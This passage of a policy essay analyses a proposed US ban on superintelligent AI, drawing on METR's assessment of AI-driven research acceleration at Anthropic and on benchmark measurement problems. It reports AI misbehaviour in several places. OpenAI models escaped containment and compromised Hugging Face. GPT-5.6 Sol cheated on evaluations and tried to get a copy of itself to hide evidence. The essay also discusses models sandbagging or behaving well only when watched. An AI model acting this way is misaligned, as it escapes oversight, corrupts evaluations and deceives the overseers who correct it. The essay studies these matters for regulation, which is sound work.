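One commenter disputed the essay's premise, saying that most proposals he had heard used training compute or limits on chips. These included the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which by his account would ban owning more than eight of the best chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad, and said it was about campaigners' language. Another reader replied that campaigners don't need statutory precision, citing the American ban on assault weapons, which had a simple name but a text that listed specific models and features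 and limited magazines to ten rounds. The lawyer accepted the distinction but insisted that campaigners must have an answer ready when a legislator asks what exactly to prohibit.

A third commenter used the same weapons ban to argue against precise lines. He said that many of the listed features concerned how military a rifle looked, while powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and that a list of AI traits could fail in the same way. He wanted governments to publish a long list of forbidden activities, also forbid any newly discovered route to superintelligence, and rely on leaders frightened enough to enforce the ban. The lawyer thought this was how a ban would fail, because companies tell their lawyers to find a way around the written text.

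A lawyer in Tokyo disagreed, saying that in his experience Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines unclear, publishes guidance that doesn't bind it, and penalises companies that exploit a loophole in bad faith. That uncertainty can keep companies further from the line than a precise rule would. But this is one practitioner's account, and a tax bill is very different from a 20-year prison sentence. The essay's author also feared that companies would move their riskiest projects to countries with looser rules.

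Perhaps the most useful suggestion was to ban everything except systems that are verifiably incapable of being AGI. A critic objected that the same logic would treat a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. Someone else replied that simple exemptions solve this, since nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon and nothing lighter than a kilogram can be one. An AI law could likewise exempt models below a certain size, or models trained only on protein structures. The analogy is weaker near the danger threshold, because physicists know the critical mass of plutonium but, as another participant noted, nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. A list of safe systems can still be useful without an exact threshold, as long as everything on the list is well below it.

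### Regulating harm, conduct or safety instead

Some opponents of a ban would not prohibit any capability. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, has long favoured regulating how AI performs in particular sectors over regulating the technology itself. Schlangen similarly complains in Reason that S. 5493 bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. On this view, the model should stay legal, and the law should punish a person who uses it to break into a hospital's computers, or make the developer pay for the damage.

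The case for liability is stronger than it may seem to someone worried about extinction. Courts already know how to decide whether a break-in happened and what it cost. A developer whose model harms nobody loses nothing, so W is close to zero. Liability also uses what developers know about their own systems. A company that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to hold it back, even if the model meets no official definition. Under a compute limit, the company can release any model that stays below the limit.

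The weakness is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe kills everyone, no court will be left to collect damages. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk, although the precaution would spare society $10 billion in expected damage.

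Legislators can make penalties apply before harm occurs. Under European data protection law, according to the lawyer's essay, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security without waiting for a deliberate breach. A similar AI law could require developers to contain models under test. OpenAI would have broken that rule in July 2026 as soon as its models escaped their isolated environment, before they compromised Hugging Face. Compulsory insurance would also help, because insurers would charge careless developers more. Rules like these would address many harms that a ban on superintelligence would not, but they would work only if a violation is survivable and somebody notices it.

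The EU AI Act also shows that a law on conduct can miss what matters most. It prohibits practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring, but according to the essay, the prohibitions apply to marketing, deploying or using the systems and don't stop a company from building them. A conduct rule for advanced AI would have to cover development and internal use, as S. 5493 does.

Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. But they argue against relying on defences and adaptation instead, saying that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than the defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have time to strike before the defences are ready. This is a good argument against relying on liability alone for the worst risks, but it doesn't show that a ban has to cover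 most professional work or every training run above 10^24 operations.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, argues that safety standards don't need to define superintelligence. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the law doesn't need to define a deadly drug. An AI developer would similarly have to show that it could keep its system under control. If no developer could show this for a superintelligent system, building one would be illegal. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which knows the most about its system.

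A regulator would still have to decide which developers must apply for approval. A rough measure such as training compute might be good enough, because wrongly including a harmless developer would cause it only some paperwork and delay. Deciding what evidence of control should satisfy the regulator is harder. A drug company can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects, but an AI developer can't run a trial in which losing control of a superintelligence is an acceptable result. It would have to rely on evidence from weaker models and confined tests. If the regulator found such evidence insufficient, it would refuse every application, and the safety standard would work as a ban until a developer produced better evidence.

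## Which line comes first, and has either been crossed?

A ban that applies only after the danger has begun is too late to prevent it, while one that covers systems already in use makes existing products illegal on its first day. A legislature might want to outlaw those products, but it ought to do so knowingly.

The order in which AI crosses the two lines matters because a ban triggered by the later line would not cover systems that have crossed only the earlier one. The evidence on automated AI research improved a great deal in November 2026, but the evidence on other professional work is older and less complete.

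### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

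The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of a doubling, mentioned earlier, relies partly on evidence it could not publish, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

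METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR's tentative best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. A statute based on how much AI accelerates research should use that lower figure.

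Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

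Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

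Two of METR's other caveats would matter in court. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal pace was a fifth higher than the measured one, a ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.6. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Since the errors could go either way, a doubling is still the best single estimate, but it describes only one company.

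### What Anthropic made of the same evidence

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which triggers extra security and monitoring. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

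The company moved towards that threshold over one autumn. Its August risk report said its models had not reached it, and in September the company still found no sustained doubling. The system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR then assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

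Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner also reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

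As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. A law that applied only to an observed doubling would not have covered Anthropic on 10 November by the company's own account, while a law that applied to an expected doubling would have. S. 5493 bans a system that displays a trait, so prosecutors would also have to say which system was illegal. A bank that held a copy of Mythos 5.2 could reply that the acceleration came from models it had never seen.

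Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She compared the public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the line. She is probably right if METR's central estimate is right, but that estimate is a doubling, so a slightly different baseline would reverse the answer.

### How much of the research AI does

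The other sense of AI research automation is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic grades its research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the measured work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

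Suppose the index measured shares of project time, and Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before. Research would then run 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, well short of a doubling. Most of the acceleration must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR the same thing, adding that they saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. So at the one company with good data, AI has greatly sped up research before automating it in the strict sense.

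OpenAI made a comparable claim about itself in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. The system is therefore useful but has not replaced any researchers.

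In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, who are outside researchers, tested whether an AI could do the whole job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the results are consistent with evidence from inside Anthropic, where AI does much of the building and people supply much of the judgement about what is worth building.

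The companies also agree that nobody has fully automated AI research. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that on 30 November Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. The blog objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the delay, but the rule does confirm that Anthropic normally uses new models to help develop their successors.

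Under S. 5493, the same model could therefore be judged to have or to lack "the capacity to automate" AI research, depending on how the phrase is read. Current systems can automate some research tasks, but none is known to be able to automate the whole process. The words "with limited human direction", from the definition of autonomous recursive self-improvement discussed earlier, give a clearer test. According to METR, people were still running the research at Anthropic in October, which suggests that this condition had not been met there.

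### "Greatly accelerate" at 1.5, 2 and 10 times

The bill's research trait qualifies its second verb with "greatly". A legislature could replace "greatly" with a number, but a number alone is not enough, because the same facts produce very different multiples depending on what one measures.

Cotra calculates that if AI improves only algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast as before for total AI progress to double, because part of that progress comes from more training compute. Let a be the yearly contribution of compute and b the contribution of algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires algorithms to contribute a + 2b, which is 2 + a/b times their old rate. If the two used to contribute equally, the multiple is 3, and if compute contributed half as much as algorithms, it is 2.5. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5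 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, output is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling output with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9 for labour, which she raises to roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find. On this view, each Anthropic researcher would be doing about ten days' work per day.

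She calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for two thirds of the output, tripling output would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

Other evidence on labour is weaker. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions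 and earlier research showing that people calibrate such answers badly.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimated productivity from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. He calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five.

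The table compares these estimates with three possible legal thresholds.

| What the law measures | Estimate for Anthropic | At least 1.5 times? | At least 2 times? | At least 10 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's own index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Very probably | Too close to call | No |
| The same growth, counting only AI's estimated share | About 1.7 | Probably | Probably not | No |
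| Growth when other laboratories' models are included | 1.4 | No | No | No |
| Researchers' labour, by Cotra's inference | About 10 | Yes | Yes | Too close to call |
| Researchers' output, by their own estimate | About 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on weak evidence |

A threshold of 1.5 on overall progress would probably ban something Anthropic already has. A threshold of 2 would lead to a trial about baselines. A threshold of 10 looks distant for overall progress, but Anthropic may already have reached it if "the process" of research means the work that researchers do, and S. 5493 doesn't specify which it means. Of the three, 2 is the worst choice for a bill introduced in early 2027, because the best available evidence puts the leading example almost exactly at that threshold.

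### Professional work that takes days

People have mistaken good test performance for practical ability before. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, by 2018 language models could beat humans at a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Two newer tests are meant to avoid this problem by using real work.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025,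 OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, gives a very different impression. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The original freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent.

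Success rates of nearly one in two and one in forty, published within about a month of each other, can't both describe how well AI did professional work. The projects were longer than OpenAI's tasks and often required several finished files in specialised formats. The fields also differed, so length alone may not explain the gap. OpenAI's test also supplies a clear brief and the necessary documents, while people in real jobs spend much of their time finding out what the client wants and which documents exist.

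Errors also accumulate over long jobs. Suppose a two-week job consists of ten day-long steps, a system gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the system repairs none of its mistakes, it completes the job with a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If it notices and repairs half of them, each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the whole job 35 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, the job succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The system is equally skilled at the individual steps in all three cases, so tests of isolated tasks reveal little about whether it can find and fix mistakes it made days earlier.

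Neither launch result can show where systems stand at the end of 2026, because both date from around the beginning of the period in which METR found Anthropic's progress doubling. More recently, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the 50 per cent time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is two working days, which is within the range of medium-duration work. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also mostly in software, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same model could prepare a merger agreement.

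Whether the broad trigger has been crossed therefore also depends on its wording. A clause that accepted a 50 per cent success rate and counted mainly programming tasks of a day or two would probably cover systems that exist now. On published evidence, no system would meet a clause that required 80 per cent success on most work lasting up to several weeks, across law, accountancy and engineering. The trigger's supporters have in mind something between these two readings, and nobody has published a test that would show whether a current system meets it.

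### Arguments about the order

AI research may be automated before most other professional work, partly because its results are often quick to check. Much of it consists of writing code and running experiments that produce a score, which shows both the AI and its supervisor whether a change helped, whereas a contract's flaws may not appear for years, until the parties fall out. AI companies also have strong reasons to automate their own staff's work first, since they own the code and the chips, understand the models' weaknesses, and gain directly from the result. A hospital that wanted to automate its administrators' work would have to buy the system, connect it to old records and persuade its insurers.

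Anthropic's figures support this argument as it applies to speeding up research, but not necessarily to replacing researchers. Choosing a research question means working for months on a vague problem without a score to guide the choice, which is roughly where the agents failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If replacing the best researchers requires that kind of judgement, a system that could do it might also be able to run a legal case or plan a factory. The professional-work trigger requires only competence at *most* tasks lasting days or weeks, so a system could plausibly meet it while still being unable to do the hardest tenth of AI research.

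AI will probably speed up research before it becomes competent at most medium-duration work or fully automates research. At Anthropic, it has already sped up research. The evidence doesn't show which of the two later stages will come first, and they could arrive close together. The gap between them would be longer if a narrow system could automate research but was poor at everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

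Most forecasts from 2026 concern research, and they give early dates. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

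These extrapolations rest on very few observations. The two published figures for the share of work that Claude leads are 1 per cent in February (treated here as exact) and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through these points reaches half of the work around February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve, which often fits the spread of a technology, passes one half in October 2026 and 90 per cent early in 2027. Both fit the data perfectly, but almost any type of curve can be fitted to two points. Neither accounts for the possibility, suggested by the Kirgis study, that the remaining work is harder.

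Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These low forecasts are a reason to give the early dates some weight, but one year's error doesn't show that the new trend will continue. The feedback model described earlier implies that the acceleration could fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

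The closest dated forecast for broad professional work is the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median of 2050, more than twenty years after Todd's 2027 for the research line. Most of that gap comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which requires far more than competence at most tasks that take days or weeks. A forecaster could therefore accept both dates and still expect the trigger on professional work to apply before 2030.

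If the new Congress that convenes in January 2027 took a year to pass a ban and Todd's extrapolation proved right, the law would take effect about when AI was doing nearly all of Anthropic's research. As of November 2026, AI has not reached a trigger set at full automation of research, but a legislature that chose that trigger could not count on the usual several years to write the rules.

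## Can the capability be measured well enough, and in time?

If a law forbids only the sale of dangerous models, an evaluator can test a model after the developer trains it, and customers get it if it passes. If a law forbids development, as S. 5493 would, testing the finished model comes too late to prevent the offence, because the developer has already built it.

Suppose a company starts a four-month training run in January, expecting the model to be legal. In May it tests the model and finds a banned capability, which may have appeared in March. Whether or not a court convicts the company, the ban has failed to keep the system from existing, and a conviction would punish the company for a wrong forecast. Under a recklessness standard, the verdict would depend on what the company had reason to expect in January, so prosecutors would need evidence about a model that didn't exist yet.

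Testing after training is also slow. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July 2026, but METR did not publish its conclusions until 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, which it had not released. The delay can be even longer for models on public sale. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity may delay a measurement until some time after release or prevent it entirely.

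### Knowing before the training run ends

Developers can try to forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4. They train a series of small models, each with several times the compute of the last, plot the scores against compute and extend the curve. The method suits scores that change smoothly, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, but success at long tasks can change abruptly. If a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes it in fewer than one attempt in 100. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. The small models would fail almost every time, so the forecaster would have hardly any successes to extrapolate from.

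Evaluators have also used tests of earlier models to forecast the risks of later ones. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research. When OpenAI later produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed that the model was such an increment, with no risky changes to its design, training incentives, or tools and access. The model's 50 per cent time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A statute could likewise let a developer rely on an approved forecast until it changed one of the features METR checked. But the regulator would most need a forecast after such a change, when the old one had lapsed.

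Even good forecasters can underestimate AI progress. On 14 January, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra expected the longest 50 per cent horizon on software tasks (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time) to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about one chance in five that it would exceed 40. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November, METR's updated chart showed GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The update uses different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But a developer who trusted the January forecast would have put the chance of a 40-hour limit affecting anyone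 in 2026 at only about one in five.

A second approach is to test the model during training. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, as a run proceeds, and a law could require them to test each one and stop at a warning level below the legal limit. The warning level has to allow for growth before the next result and for error in the test. If the limit is L, the time horizon can grow by a factor of k between results, and a test can understate it by a factor of m, the developer has to stop at

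L / (k × m).

A plausible value for m is 2.3, based on *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026). The horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, and a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon can also double between checkpoints, a 40-hour limit requires a stop at 40 / (2 × 2.3), or 8.7 hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had already passed that, so a cautious stopping rule for a distant limit can amount to a ban on products already on sale.

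Checkpoint tests can also give false reassurance. Developers usually train a model to use tools and work through long tasks late in training, so an early checkpoint may fail at jobs that the finished model will do easily. A fair test would require putting each checkpoint through a short version of the later training, which costs money and still leaves out any gains from a better scaffold.

Training compute avoids the timing problem because the developer can calculate it before starting, but a compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve and never measures ability directly. Compute would work better for deciding who has to test than for proving what a model can do. Above a given amount, the law could require a developer to file a forecast, test checkpoints and stop at the warning level. The offence would then be skipping a test or training past a warning, both of which the developer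 knows about at the time. A company that followed every step and still produced a banned system would have to hand it over or destroy it, but nobody would go to prison for a result the company had not expected.

### One model and three results

A test's result can depend as much on the rules as on the model. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a prohibited strategy. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

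METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same attempts. Under each calculation, a statute that banned any system with a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 hours or more would apply to the model as follows.

| How the evaluator scores cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
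| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Banned |

METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of work. It is so high because excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

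METR's standard practice is to score cheating as failure. This makes sense if the law is about professional work, since an accountant who copied last year's answers wouldn't have done the accounts. If the law is about danger, scoring cheating only as failure loses information. A model that breaks into the marking system has shown the capacity to get round restrictions, which S. 5493 lists separately, but it hasn't shown that it could do 270 hours of work without cheating. Evaluators should count the attempt as a failure when measuring the time horizon and record it as evidence of the capacity to get round restrictions. A statute would also have to specify the instructions given to the model, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

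The intervals also make it important who has the burden of proof. If a prosecutor has to show that the whole interval lies above 40 hours, neither of the first two estimates is enough. If the developer has to show that it all lies below 40, it couldn't do so for Sol even on the most favourable scoring, because that interval reaches exactly 40. METR instead used OpenAI's scores on other tests and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. An expert regulator could reason like that when deciding on a licence, but a clause that consists of a single number wouldn't allow this.

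### The same model in a different scaffold

A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 per cent with a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. A law that banned systems scoring above 80 per cent would cover Astra only if regulators relied on the test with the second scaffold.

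The gap was wider at the "low" setting for reasoning effort, where the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. With the Standard scaffold, the model did better with no reasoning effort (35.2 per cent) than with low effort, so an evaluator has to test every setting rather than assume that more effort raises the score. The 99.9 per cent run cost less than the 62.7 per cent run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

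ARC Prize publishes both because the Standard scaffold allows a fair comparison by giving every company's model the same conditions, while the other shows what customers can get from the product. The second result is more useful for a safety law, where what matters is what a system can do in its owner's hands.

Weak elicitation was a known problem before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly in the official test. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI had a commercial reason to correct the low score, whereas a developer facing a ban would have a strong reason to leave it uncorrected. The tester therefore needs the developer's best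 scaffolds as well as its model, and should treat any score as a minimum because someone may later write a better scaffold.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model does badly on purpose, or behaves well only while evaluators are watching, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves in later use. METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this conduct was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said a test before release can't settle whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better. To find out, evaluators need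 deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Too few long tasks

METR tested Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, in which only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. The margin of error around a success rate of 50 per cent is roughly 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of independent tasks. With five tasks the margin is 44 points, so a model that succeeds about half the time is hard to distinguish from one that nearly always succeeds. Reducing the margin to 10 points requires 96 tasks. The shorter tasks help because METR fits a curve through all its results, but a suite with so few long tasks provides little evidence about whether a model has reached a 40-hour limit.

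Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Many people took the estimate as a sign that progress had sped up, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Indirect methods don't remove the uncertainty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, whereas METR's direct measurement was "at least 16". Both could be right, and a 40-hour limit falls between them.

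The human times are uncertain too. Cotra notes that METR had to guess some of them, more often for the long tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A system measured at 30 hours would then measure between 38 and 44 hours, which could put it below or above the limit. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. That stability is useful for forecasting, but a court has to decide whether a particular system is above a fixed level.

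The required success rate changes the result even more. At 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. At 80 per cent it was 27 minutes, according to the technology site The Decoder, a ratio of about 11. For Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of four hours at 80 per cent, the ratio was at least 4. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they grow by a factor of 4 in about seven months and by a factor of 11 in about a year. A legislature that changed "half" to "four fifths" in a 40-hour clause would therefore delay the ban by roughly seven months to a year.

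Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in the old suite, which should ease the shortage of long tasks, and also work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A clause that specifies only a number of hours could therefore ban a system because it can complete week-long programming tasks, even if it fails at shorter work of another kind.

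Records of real work also suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks there than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time on the companies' own work. His estimates are about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while those based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the field may need only a tenth as long. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. His numbers are rough, but even a threefold error would leave a large gap between test tasks and everyday work.

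### Testing for professional work

A trigger based on the automation of most professional work needs a large set of paid tasks, kept secret so that developers can't train on them. METR already keeps most of its tasks unpublished. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the public ones, a payment program that has to match transactions across currencies and time zones. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete the task. An agency would need thousands of such tasks, from many professions.

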